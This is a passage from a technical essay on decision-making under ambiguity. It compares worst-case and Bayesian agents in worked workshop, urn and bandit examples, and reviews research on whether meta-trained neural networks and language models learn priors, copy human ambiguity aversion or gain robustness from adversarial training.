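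This agent's wait depends on α but not on the size of the possible loss. If the loss from an accident were a million instead of 100, the agent with α at 0.1 would still accept after 22 uses, even though a faulty machine has almost a 10 per cent chance of running that long without an accident. An expected-value agent that started at even odds would wait for 110 uses. A worst-case agent that prunes its set can therefore be less cautious than an ordinary Bayesian about the largest losses, unless the designer lowers α as the stakes rise.

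Epstein and Schneider apply their method to an investor who has to estimate the average return on shares. In the simplest version, with very frequent trading, the investor's range for the average monthly return is

$$\text{sample mean} \pm \frac{\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns and *t* is the number of months on record. For American shares σ is about 5.5 per cent. With α at 0.1, the range extends 1.07 percentage points either side of the mean after ten years and 0.54 points after forty. When shares look attractive, the worst case is the bottom of the range, so a longer record with the same mean leads the investor to hold more of them. A Bayesian investor with logarithmic utility holds an amount that depends on the mean alone, whether it comes from ten years of data or forty. Here the agent with the cautious rule is the one that responds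 to the amount of evidence.

Some ambiguity remains however long the agent watches. In another of Epstein and Schneider's examples, an urn holds five balls, each black or white. A single coin toss permanently fixes the colour of one ball. Before every draw, a new administrator chooses the other four, which must include at least one of each colour. At the start, the chance of drawing black is between 30 and 70 per cent. If more than half of a long series of draws are black, the agent becomes confident that the permanent ball is black, and the range moves to between 40 and 80 per cent. The agent has learned something useful, since a bet on black now has a better worst case, but the range is as wide as before. The workshop would be similar if a different technician serviced the machine every night. The agent could learn about the machine from a long safe record, but would learn very little about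 tonight's technician.

*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* offers another model in which ambiguity survives learning. The model is meant to explain an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues (2015) in which people's violations of Savage's sure-thing principle did not fade. In *Robust Exploratory Stopping Under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Wong and Park (2025) cite the possibility of lasting ambiguity as a reason to build worst-case reasoning into learning agents from the start.

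### Sets from which nothing can be learned

A set of priors can be so wide that no amount of ordinary evidence narrows it, a problem philosophers call inertia. Suppose the workshop agent admits every fault probability strictly between 0 and 100 per cent and updates each one. After 65 uneventful uses, the prior that started at 99 per cent has fallen to 9.5 per cent, but the one that started at 99.9 per cent is still at 51 per cent. However many uses the agent watches, some priors started high enough to remain near 100 per cent, so the range doesn't narrow even though every probability in it falls.

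| Uncertainty set | How the agent revises it | Uneventful uses before it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fault probability 1% to 15% | Updates each member | 5 |
| Fault probability 1% to 99% | Updates each member | 65 |
| Every probability strictly between 0 and 100% | Updates each member | Never |
| "Sound" and "faulty" | Updates each member | Never |
| "Sound" and "faulty" | Drops poor fits, α = 0.1 | 22 |
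| "Sound" and "faulty" | Drops poor fits, α = 0.001 | 66 |

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that shows inertia by design. It chooses repeatedly between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may pick new probabilities within those limits before every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had given a higher reward in every round so far.

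Aryal and colleagues argue that this is correct because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. That is a good reason if the mechanism can change the odds. If the odds are fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent receives 0.3 less per round on average, forever, when a few dozen pulls would have been enough to identify the better arm.

The comparison is also weak evidence against Bayesian agents in general, because each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme combination of the two probabilities. Those that chose the first arm risked a shortfall of 0.5 per round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have picked the second arm.

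### When evidence widens the range

An agent can become less certain after learning something, whatever it learns. This is called dilation. Epstein and Schneider's urn gives a mild case. The agent starts with a probability of exactly 50 per cent that the permanent ball is black. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with α at 0.1 has a range from 40 to 80 per cent. A black draw is strong evidence that the permanent ball is black if the administrator put in mostly white balls, but weaker evidence if the administrator put in mostly black ones. The agent does not know which, so each draw adds some of its uncertainty about the administrators to its estimate for the permanent ball.

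A more troublesome case arises when the new machine has a gauge of unknown reliability. Suppose the agent knows from the maker's records that 5 per cent of new machines are faulty, so the new machine is worth 1.49 and the agent prefers it to the old one. The gauge should show green if the machine is sound and red if it is faulty, but its chance of being right could be anything from 10 per cent, if somebody wired it backwards, to 90 per cent.

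If the gauge shows green, the chance of a fault falls to 0.6 per cent at the highest accuracy and rises to 32 per cent at the lowest. If it shows red, the two figures are reversed. Either reading therefore turns a fault probability of exactly 5 per cent into a range from 0.6 to 32 per cent. The new machine is worth −1.28 at 32 per cent, so a worst-case agent that updates each member of its set goes back to the old machine after either reading.

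Before looking at the gauge, the agent could have planned to use the new machine whatever the reading. That plan is worth 1.49 at every accuracy in the set, but after looking, the agent abandons it and gets 1 instead. If it can foresee this, it will prefer not to look, and would give up as much as 0.49 to have the gauge covered. An expected-value agent never needs to give up anything to avoid information, because it can always carry out the plan it would have followed without it. If the expected-value agent's prior treats high and low accuracies symmetrically, the reading leaves its probability of a fault at 5 per cent.

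### Abandoned plans and the case against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein rest much of their case against ambiguity aversion on examples like the one in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier version of their 2009 critique. An Ellsberg urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can take a free bet that pays 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is black or yellow. Alternatively, it can pay a small fee for a bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow and, if it is not, lets the agent choose between betting 10 on black and 10 on red.

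A worst-case agent pays the fee and plans to bet on red, so that it wins on red or yellow, which has a known chance of two thirds. Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of black now lies anywhere from one third to 1, and the chance of red anywhere from 0 to two thirds. Betting on black is worth at least 3.33 and betting on red may be worth nothing, so the agent switches to black. It now wins on black or yellow, just as it would have with the free bet, but it has paid the fee, so it does worse than the free bet whichever ball is drawn.

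An agent that foresees the switch can avoid the fee, but it then has a reason to refuse to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose to ignore free data for this reason should be embarrassed. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away a packet of cigarettes to avoid temptation, since the craving is a fact about the smoker's body. But the ambiguity-averse agent's difficulty comes from how it models the world, which it could change.

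If the agent can force itself to keep to its plans, it avoids both problems, but its choices can then depend on money it has already spent, which economics students learn to ignore. Suppose it can pay 3 in advance to receive 10 if the ball is yellow, and will choose between betting on black and betting on red if it is not. After paying, the agent keeps to its plan of betting on red. If the price had been above 3.33, it would not have paid, and it would have bet on black. In both cases, it has the same information about the ball when it bets, and the payoffs of the two bets differ by the same amounts.

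Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that these results, including the refusal of free information, reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The gauge example partly supports this reply, because an agent that doesn't know how to read a signal has a reason to be wary of acting on it. But that wariness would justify ignoring the gauge and using the new machine as planned. It doesn't explain why the agent should make the same change of plan whether the gauge reads green or red.

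### Keeping to the plan

One way to prevent reversals is to require the set to be rectangular, a condition Epstein and Schneider identified in 2003. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the possible observations with other members' beliefs after each observation. An agent with such a set can update each member separately and will never want to abandon its plan.

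The gauge agent's set is not rectangular. To make it rectangular, a designer would have to combine the belief that follows a green reading when the gauge is bad with the belief that follows a red reading when the gauge is good. Both put the chance of a fault at 32 per cent, so the enlarged set includes an overall fault probability of 32 per cent, although the agent knows that the figure is 5 per cent. With this set, the agent refuses the new machine both before and after it looks at the gauge, so it becomes consistent by making the worse of its two choices from the start.

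Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to rectangularity because whether a set meets the condition depends on what the agent will learn. In their urn, the set is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is black, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. They argue that a theory of rational choice has to cover both cases.

Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* characterises rules for revising beliefs that keep the agent to its original plan. In the urn example, the agent could discard every prior that puts the chance of red below one sixth. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it would then value red and black equally and have no reason to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that such an agent draws different conclusions from the same fact depending on what it had planned to do.

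Infra-Bayesianism, the framework of partial hypotheses, keeps the whole set and remembers what the agent would have received if it had observed something else. Aryal and colleagues implement a finite version. Each member of their set consists of a probability distribution μ over complete histories, a scale λ, and a number *b* called the offset. If *f* gives the payoff of each history, the member values a policy at

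$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the members is highest. When an observation arrives, let *L* equal 1 for histories that agree with it and 0 for those that do not. The agent keeps only the part of μ that agrees with the observation, without scaling it back up to 1 for each member separately. It then adds the payoff expected from the excluded histories to the offset:

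$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]$$

A final step rescales the whole set at once, which does not affect the agent's choice.

Suppose the gauge agent planned to use the new machine in either case and now sees green. The table shows the two extreme accuracies, which are enough because the values change linearly between them. Each payoff is already multiplied by the probability of its reading.

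| Gauge accuracy | Offset from "red" | New machine after "green" | Total for new | Old machine after "green" | Total for old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.669 | −0.179 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1.809 |
| 90% | −0.179 | 1.669 | 1.49 | 0.86 | 0.681 |

The lowest total is 1.49 for the new machine and 0.681 for the old one, so the agent keeps to its plan. (Aryal and colleagues require offsets that are never negative. Adding the same constant to every payoff would ensure this without changing the choice.) If green on the gauge is bad news, then red would have been good news, and the offset makes the calculation account for both. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. In a test on four ordinary two-armed problems, Aryal and colleagues' agent with a single-member set matched a standard Bayesian agent exactly.

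Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection to Hanany and Klibanoff applies here too, because the agent's response to green depends on payoffs it can no longer receive. In the gauge example, this seems a small drawback to accept for getting 1.49 instead of 1.

The offset doesn't cure inertia, because the original plan may be never to learn. Suppose the workshop agent has only "sound" and "faulty" in its set and considers the plan "watch 300 uses, then use the new machine if there has been no accident". If the machine is faulty, this plan does worse than staying with the old machine by 9.2 × 0.9³⁰⁰, which is less than a trillionth. The worst-case agent still rejects the plan, because the old machine guarantees 1 and any risk lowers the guaranteed amount. An agent that minimises its largest regret would accept the same plan with 22 uses instead of 300, because the most it could then lose on average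 by switching is less than the 1 it could lose by staying. Inertia therefore comes partly from judging plans by their lowest payoff, and a rule without prior weights can avoid it.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues also measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution when one of two arms may be dangerous. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, neither arm is dangerous. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Their worst-case agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Some choose by expected value alone, and others explore by Thompson sampling.

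The regret in the table is the expected shortfall from a policy that knows everything about the world, added up over the run.

| Worlds | Agent | Prior that the world is risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Worst-case | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
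| 99% risky | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% risky | Worst-case | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the worst-case agent did exactly as well as the expected-value Bayesian with the right prior, without needing to be given that prior. The Bayesian that began 99 per cent sure of safety had a catastrophe in about two runs out of three. Evidence came too late to help it, because the first clear sign of a risky world is the catastrophe. In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent learned which arm was better and then avoided it, so its median regret was about a hundred times that of the expected-value Bayesian.

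These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. On that basis, each pull of that arm in a risky world loses 9.6 on average relative to the other arm, while avoiding it in a safe world, where it is the better arm, loses 0.4 per round. An agent that pulls it until the first catastrophe would lose about 609 on average in a risky world, and an agent that always avoids it would lose 40 in a safe one. Always avoiding it therefore gives the smaller average loss if more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky.

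In every run with a wrong prior, the prior was too optimistic. Aryal and colleagues did not test an agent with a pessimistic prior in a safe world, so their experiment cannot show whether the worst-case agent's losses in that world come from its decision rule or would affect any cautious agent. The results below for that missing case are calculated from their set-up, not observed in an experiment.

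In a safe world, the expected-value Bayesian with a 99 per cent prior on "risky" avoids whichever arm seems better. Pulling that arm is worthwhile only if the chance of a risky world is below 4 per cent, because the extra 0.4 per pull has to outweigh an expected loss of 10 in a risky world. The agent therefore gets no evidence about the danger, like the lone agent at the old machine.

The agent learns little from the few times it pulls the better arm by mistake. A payout of 1 is equally likely in both kinds of world. A payout of 0 has a probability of 0.30 in a safe world and 0.29 in a risky one, so seeing one lowers the odds that the world is risky by only a thirtieth. Even if the agent pulled the better arm in all 100 rounds and got 0 every time, it would still put the chance of a risky world at 77 per cent. The agent would therefore make practically the same choices as the worst-case agent,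 with a median regret of about 40 and no catastrophes.

The experiment therefore shows that caution helps in dangerous worlds and hurts in safe ones, but it does not separate caution in the decision rule from caution in the prior. One way to separate them would be to let both agents watch somebody else pull the better arm. In a safe world, the pessimistic Bayesian would start pulling that arm after watching about 760 pulls, but the worst-case agent would keep avoiding it. Its set would still include "risky", which has no weight that the evidence could reduce.

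## Why training on average reward produces a prior

The worst-case agent in the trap-bandit experiment takes a minimum because its programmers wrote one. A short argument suggests that training a neural network can only give it a prior:

1. Training adjusts the network to raise its average reward over tasks drawn from a fixed task distribution.
2. The policy with the highest average reward is Bayes-optimal, with the task distribution as its prior.
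3. Training gets close to that policy.
4. Putting nastier tasks into the distribution therefore changes the prior, and the network still chooses by expected value.

Ordinary meta-training maximises average reward, although engineers can change the objective. The policy with the highest average reward is Bayes-optimal, which can be proved algebraically. The evidence is mixed on whether training gets close to that policy.

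### From an average to Bayes' rule

Suppose engineers sample 1,000 workshops, and the new machine is faulty in 200 of them. In each workshop, the network watches a colleague use the machine and predicts whether the next use will end in an accident, without being told whether the machine is faulty. After eight uses, about 86 of the faulty machines and all 800 sound ones have had no accident. These 886 workshops look identical to the network, so it has to make the same prediction in all of them. The machine is faulty in 9.7 per cent of them, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from a prior of 20 per cent. Since a faulty machine causes an accident in 10 per cent of uses, the best prediction is a 0.97 per cent chance of an accident. The engineers did not have to program Bayes' rule, because the workshops with a different record had already dropped out of the comparison. Ortega and colleagues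 call data of this kind "Bayes-filtered".

Their general derivation starts with prediction. Let *P*(θ) be the frequency of task θ in training, τ a sequence of observations, and π(τ) the probability the network gives to that sequence. The network's loss is −ln π(τ), which is large when it gave a low probability to what actually happened. Its average loss is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,[-\ln \pi(\tau)] = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

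The individual tasks have dropped out of the right-hand side, leaving only their weighted mixture *P*(τ). The loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the relative entropy of *P* from π, which is zero only when the two are equal. The best predictor is therefore the mixture itself, and its forecast of the next observation *x_t*, given the earlier ones, is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

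This is the average of the tasks' own forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

The same reasoning works for choices. Take a history *h*, meaning everything the network has seen and done so far in an episode. Among the training episodes in which *h* occurs, the tasks appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities. (The network's own earlier actions don't distort these proportions, because it chose them without knowing the task.) If *Q*(*a*, *h*, θ) is the average future reward in task θ from taking action *a* and then continuing with the policy, the average across those episodes is

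$$Q(a,h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,Q(a,h,\theta)$$

If the network took an action with a lower posterior expected future reward than another available one, switching would raise its overall average reward. A policy that cannot be improved this way takes the action with the highest posterior expected future reward after every history it reaches, so it is Bayes-optimal. Future reward includes what the agent gains by learning about the task, so the policy also explores as much as its prior justifies.

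This derivation still holds when the training tasks are harsher. If engineers raise the share of faulty machines from 20 to 99 per cent, the best network waits for 65 uneventful uses instead of 8, as the hand-written agent did. If they keep the share at 20 per cent but make an accident cost 1,000, it waits for 31. In both cases, a long enough safe record changes its choice. A network trained on unknown urns with mostly red balls would also switch urns in the swap test. Grau-Moya and colleagues call Bayes-optimal agents ambiguity-neutral because these agents act as if they knew the odds.

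Ortega and colleagues treat this as a limitation. They note that minimising an expected loss ignores the spread of losses and produces strategies that are brittle when the agent's model is wrong. One remedy they mention is to let the tasks depend on the agent's performance, which means the task distribution is no longer fixed.

### How close training gets on small problems

Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks behave almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. They tested this on 14 problems simple enough for the Bayes-optimal solution to be computed: ten prediction problems, such as predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias, and four with two levers. For each problem, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then converged on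 that solution. The networks were trained on episodes of 20 steps but still behaved well when episodes ran to 30.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory states with those of a Bayesian agent. To predict coin flips, a Bayesian agent needs to store only how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers trained a separate network to translate one agent's memory state into the other's, then checked whether the translated state produced the right output. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, so the network's memory contained the information that Bayes' rule requires. The reverse translation was often less accurate, which they attribute to the networks storing more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian agent in the same state but may leave a network in two different ones, and nothing in the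 training discourages this.

The match in outputs is more convincing than the match between memory states. The match between memory states is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks did well on that measure in the lever problems. A large random network probably gives every history its own state, from which one can recover almost anything.

These results strongly support the argument for small, mild problems. None of the 14 problems contained a rare catastrophe. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges on it. They add that one or both conditions may fail in more complex problems.

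### Tasks that training never sampled

If no task in the training distribution can produce a certain history, what the network does after that history has no effect on its average reward. For example, if none of the sampled workshops has a machine with a full-speed setting, a network that would always try that setting and one that would never try it can both have a perfect score. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour on inputs absent from training depends on how it generalises, particularly when sequences are longer than the training sequences.

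The argument that training only produces a prior therefore does not predict the agent's behaviour outside the support of the task distribution. This failure gives a designer who wants caution there no reason to expect it.

Very rare tasks can have the same effect. Suppose one workshop in 10,000 has a dormant fault that causes a loss of a million at full speed. That loss averages 100 per workshop, so the Bayes-optimal policy avoids full speed. But if the engineers sample only 10,000 workshops, there is a 37 per cent chance that none has the fault. The network would then have learned only from workshops where full speed was safe.

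Aswadi and colleagues found a way to examine the probabilities a trained network implicitly assigns to unfamiliar tasks. They had a transformer, the type of network used in language models, extend a sequence with its own predictions, then calculated which task the extended sequence implied. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over tasks, which is the network's prior if it starts with no data and its posterior if it starts with some observations. For example, when a network trained on coins of every bias was given 32 tosses with 5 heads, its posterior closely matched the one that Bayes' rule gives.

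Aswadi and colleagues then trained networks on only a few tasks and showed them data from other tasks. When the data came from a new urn of coloured balls, the network's posterior was close to the Bayesian posterior that assumes the urn is one of those used in training. When the task was to fit a linear formula, the posterior matched neither the Bayesian answer for the eight training tasks nor the one for a broad range of tasks. They don't know whether the network departed from both or whether their method fails in such cases.

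*Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes earlier work in which transformers closely followed Bayesian predictors on the function families they were trained on, and on mixtures of those families, but not on other families. The paper therefore uses the Bayesian answer as a benchmark for testing networks, without assuming that they reach it.

### Networks that learn a different prior

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that networks can depart from the Bayesian answer even on the tasks they trained on. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example the network saw had eight inputs and one output, which was calculated by multiplying each input by the corresponding hidden number, adding the results, and then adding some noise. From up to 16 examples, the network had to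 learn to predict further outputs. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks from a bell-shaped distribution over all possible tasks and trained the network only on those.

They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. The "narrow" predictor's prior contained only the training tasks, so no other predictor could have a lower average loss in training. The "broad" predictor's prior was the whole bell-shaped distribution.

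With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the narrow predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards the broad one and did much better than the narrow predictor on new tasks. The researchers then gave it more data from the same tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this moved the network away from the broad predictor. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer, even though copying the narrow predictor would have given a lower training loss. Too little training doesn't seem to be the reason, because a smaller network, which had a lower threshold, kept the same threshold when the researchers trained it for four times as long.

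So training does not always get close to the best policy for its own task distribution. But this gives little reason to expect a worst-case rule, because the network moved from one prior to another and both predictors average over hypotheses. The experiment also tested only prediction, not choice between actions. The result does suggest that a network's prior may differ from the list of tasks it trained on. An engineer who adds a few thousand carefully chosen bad workshops may get a network that has learned a smoother distribution around them, which could be more or less pessimistic than the engineer intended.

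The prior can also change during training. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced transient generalization, in which a network trained on a moderate number of tasks first resembles the broad predictor and later settles on the narrow one. With 32 training tasks, they saw this in both the urn and the linear-formula problems, in the networks' posteriors as well as their predictions. The prior therefore depends partly on when engineers stop training.

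Close agreement with a Bayesian predictor may also reveal little about the prior, because predictors with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the gap between a transformer and a Bayesian predictor on problems drawn from several families. The gap shrank quickly as the transformer saw more examples and had essentially disappeared after three or four. A pessimistic prior has most influence on the first few choices, so a designer would need to check for it there.

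### Worst-case guarantees from average-case training

Training on an average can still produce a network that performs well on every task distribution close to the one it trained on. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove this for problems in which a transformer has to predict a number from examples. They measure the distance between the training distribution π and a later distribution μ by

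$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)=\sum_\theta\frac{\mu(\theta)^2}{\pi(\theta)}-1$$

This is large when later tasks are ones that were rare in training, and infinite if any of them never occurred. The network's average squared error on the later tasks, not counting unavoidable noise, is at most

$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,\mathcal{E}}+2B$$

where *R* is a limit on the size of the average outputs that the network has to predict. The quantity 𝓔 is the amount by which the network's average loss in training exceeds the Bayesian predictor's, and *B* is the Bayesian predictor's own error on the later tasks.

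The table shows how close the network must be to the Bayesian predictor in training to keep the first term of the bound at 0.1, when *R* is 1 and every machine the network meets after training is faulty.

| Share of faulty machines in training | χ² + 1 | Largest permissible 𝓔 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.000125 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.0000125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.00000006 |
| None | Infinite | No guarantee |

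Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough training data can make 𝓔 as small as desired. For two broad classes of problem, they also show that *B* shrinks with the number of examples at a rate no method could improve on, even one designed with knowledge of the later distribution. The guarantee covers every distribution within a chosen χ² distance, so it holds for the worst case among them even though the network never takes a minimum. In their simulation, a transformer given 30 examples of each task had an error on shifted tasks close to its error on unshifted ones.

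Engineers can extend this protection by giving unusual tasks more weight in training. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study distributions with heavy tails, in which tasks far from the typical ones are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. They prove that after *T* observations, a Bayesian predictor's remaining error in identifying the true task θ* is at most roughly proportional to

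$$\frac{\ln\big(1/\pi(\theta^*)\big)}{T}$$

where π(θ*) is the density that the training distribution gives to that task. This is the same logarithm that set the workshop agent's waiting time. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, ln(1/π(θ*)) is about 51 if the training distribution is normal. It is only about 9.7 for a heavy-tailed alternative with the same variance (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), so the predictor needs about a fifth as many observations for the same bound.

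Azizian and Hasan then trained transformers on linear-formula problems. With unlimited training tasks, networks trained on light-tailed distributions did best on later tasks close to the training ones, while those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on distant tasks. With few training tasks, the networks trained on heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on distant tasks. The theory predicts this, because a small sample represents a heavy-tailed distribution poorly. An engineer who wants a network to cope with extreme workshops therefore needs to include extreme workshops in training and sample many more workshops overall.

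A larger network can also tolerate larger shifts in its later tasks. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) imagine an opponent who may move the later tasks themselves by a limited distance. The opponent appears only in their analysis, and the network trains on an ordinary average. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that the tolerable shift grows at least as fast as the square root of the network's capacity, so tolerating twice the shift takes at most about four times the capacity. In simulations that broke some of the theorem's assumptions, the exponent was 0.453 instead of 0.5. Tests on 21 language models gave only qualitative support, and extra size helped only models that could already learn from examples.

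All these results concern the accuracy of predictions, which is different from caution. In an unusual workshop, a robust network may correctly estimate the chance of a fault at 2 per cent, but if it chooses by expected value, it will still use the machine.

### Copying people who avoid ambiguity

A network can also acquire cautious behaviour by imitation. Language models first train to predict text, and much of that text records what people chose and why. If those people avoided ambiguity, a model that accurately predicts their choices will avoid it too.

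Suppose 60 per cent of the people in the training data are ambiguity-averse and take the known urn whichever colour wins, while the other 40 per cent are indifferent and pick at random. Before seeing any choices, a Bayesian predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that a person will take the known urn when black wins. If the person does so, the probability that they are ambiguity-averse rises to 75 per cent, and the chance that they will also take the known urn when red wins rises to 87.5 per cent. A network that chooses by sampling from these predictions will take the known urn both times in 70 per cent of cases, even though it has one prior, updates by Bayes' rule and never calculates a worst case.

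Ortega and colleagues describe a form of meta-training in which the network learns to match an expert's actions instead of maximising reward. The best imitator gives each action the average of the probabilities that the experts would give it, weighted by the posterior over tasks. Their experts act optimally in each task, but the derivation also holds for experts that don't. If the experts follow the worst-case rule, the imitator's actions will follow it too.

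A model that copies a cautious decision rule from people may fail to follow it in situations unlike those in which people demonstrated it, for the same reasons that a network's behaviour is uncertain on tasks outside its training. If engineers then train the model for average reward, that training will also reward it for dropping the rule wherever caution lowers the average.

Tests of language models show strong ambiguity aversion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose, at various stakes, between a gamble with known even odds and a draw from an urn with unknown odds. Most models chose the known odds almost every time, far more often than people typically do. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which looks for human biases in language models, also tests for ambiguity aversion, using one of Ellsberg's problems.

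An agent that usually chooses the known gamble may have a cautious decision rule, but it may also have a single biased prior or be indifferent between the gambles. As with Ellsberg's urns, experimenters need to swap the winning colour to rule out the biased prior, and add a small premium to the prize on the unknown urn to rule out indifference.

Imitation could also produce near-unanimous choices, even though people's own choices vary more. If a predictor estimates that 80 per cent of people would take the known urn, and it always gives the most probable answer, it will take the known urn every time. Ellsberg's problems are famous, so a model may have learned the textbook answer to them without learning a general attitude to unknown odds.

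Another result in *Sparks of Rationality* fits the imitation account. Studies have found that sadness can make people more neutral towards ambiguity. Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B also became more neutral when steered towards sadness with one of the paper's two methods. An attitude that changes with a simulated mood seems more likely to come from human examples than from a fixed minimum over a set of hypotheses, although two small models are weak evidence.

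## Training against an adversary

The argument that training can only produce a prior assumes that engineers maximise average reward over a fixed task distribution. They can instead add an adversary, a procedure that makes training harder wherever the network is currently weak. The adversary may choose which tasks the network faces, or it may interfere within given tasks, for example by altering what the network observes. *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures* (2020) draws this distinction between an adversary that learns a prior over tasks and one that manipulates the data or the case to be predicted.

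Both designs put a worst case into the training objective, but the trained network may still act like an expected-value agent with a suitable prior.

### An adversary that chooses the tasks

Luedtke, Carone and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to learn from data*, used a task-choosing adversary to construct statistical methods. They started from Wald's picture of statistics as a game between a statistician, who must estimate something from data, and Nature, who picks the distribution that generates the data. In their version, each player is a neural network. The statistician's network takes a data set and returns an estimate. Nature's network turns random numbers into distributions, so its weights determine a prior. The two improve in turn:

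1. Nature's network produces a batch of distributions, and the computer simulates a data set from each.
2. The statistician's network makes its estimates, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average error.
3. Training adjusts the weights of Nature's network to increase that error, and the loop starts again.

The network and the adversary can keep reacting to each other without settling. Suppose the adversary sets the share of faulty machines in the workshop to maximise the network's regret. If the network always uses the new machine, the adversary makes every machine faulty. The network then switches to the old machine, the adversary makes none of the machines faulty, and the network switches back. This cycle never ends if each player jumps straight to its best reply. If both take small steps, the average of their moves over many rounds approaches the minimax-regret solution, in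 which the network uses the new machine about one time in ten.

Luedtke and colleagues found that alternating updates sometimes settled on poor solutions. For one group of prediction problems, they instead searched at each step for the distribution on which the current network did worst, and trained against that. They prove that if the error is a convex function of the procedure, and any procedure is allowed, then after *K* steps the worst-case error exceeds the lowest possible by at most order (ln *K*)/√*K*. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly.

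The results were good but uneven. In one problem, Luedtke and colleagues' network had to estimate an average between −*m* and *m* from a single reading with normally distributed error. For various values of *m*, its worst-case error was within 5 per cent of the lowest possible. Compared with ordinary least squares, the network's worst-case error was 23 per cent lower in one of two regression problems and 8 per cent higher in the other.

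If training converges, Nature's network produces a least favourable prior, and the statistician's network does well on average under it. The adversary automates the search for a pessimistic prior, so engineers no longer have to guess how many bad tasks to include. However, the finished network may still choose by expected value.

The adversary's prior suits only the problem it was given. Suppose the workshop network watches a fixed number of uses before it chooses, and the adversary again maximises regret. With 22 uses to watch, the adversary settles on making 52 per cent of machines faulty. With 65, it makes 99 per cent faulty, because the longer record would expose most of the faults. A network that had learned the 99 per cent prior and then saw only 22 uneventful uses would put the chance of a fault at 91 per cent and refuse, whereas the minimax-regret choice after those 22 uses is to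 accept about half the time.

Training also builds the uncertainty set into the network's weights. In the single-reading problem, if *m* is 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on −1 and half on 1. The best estimate from a reading *x* is then tanh *x*, which is always below 1. If someone later discovers that the average could be as high as 5, the network will still give estimates below 1. When the true average is 5, its squared error will be above 16, whereas reporting the reading itself would give an average squared error of 1. The network's only input is the data, so engineers would have to retrain it to change *m*.

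### Finding the rare tasks that matter

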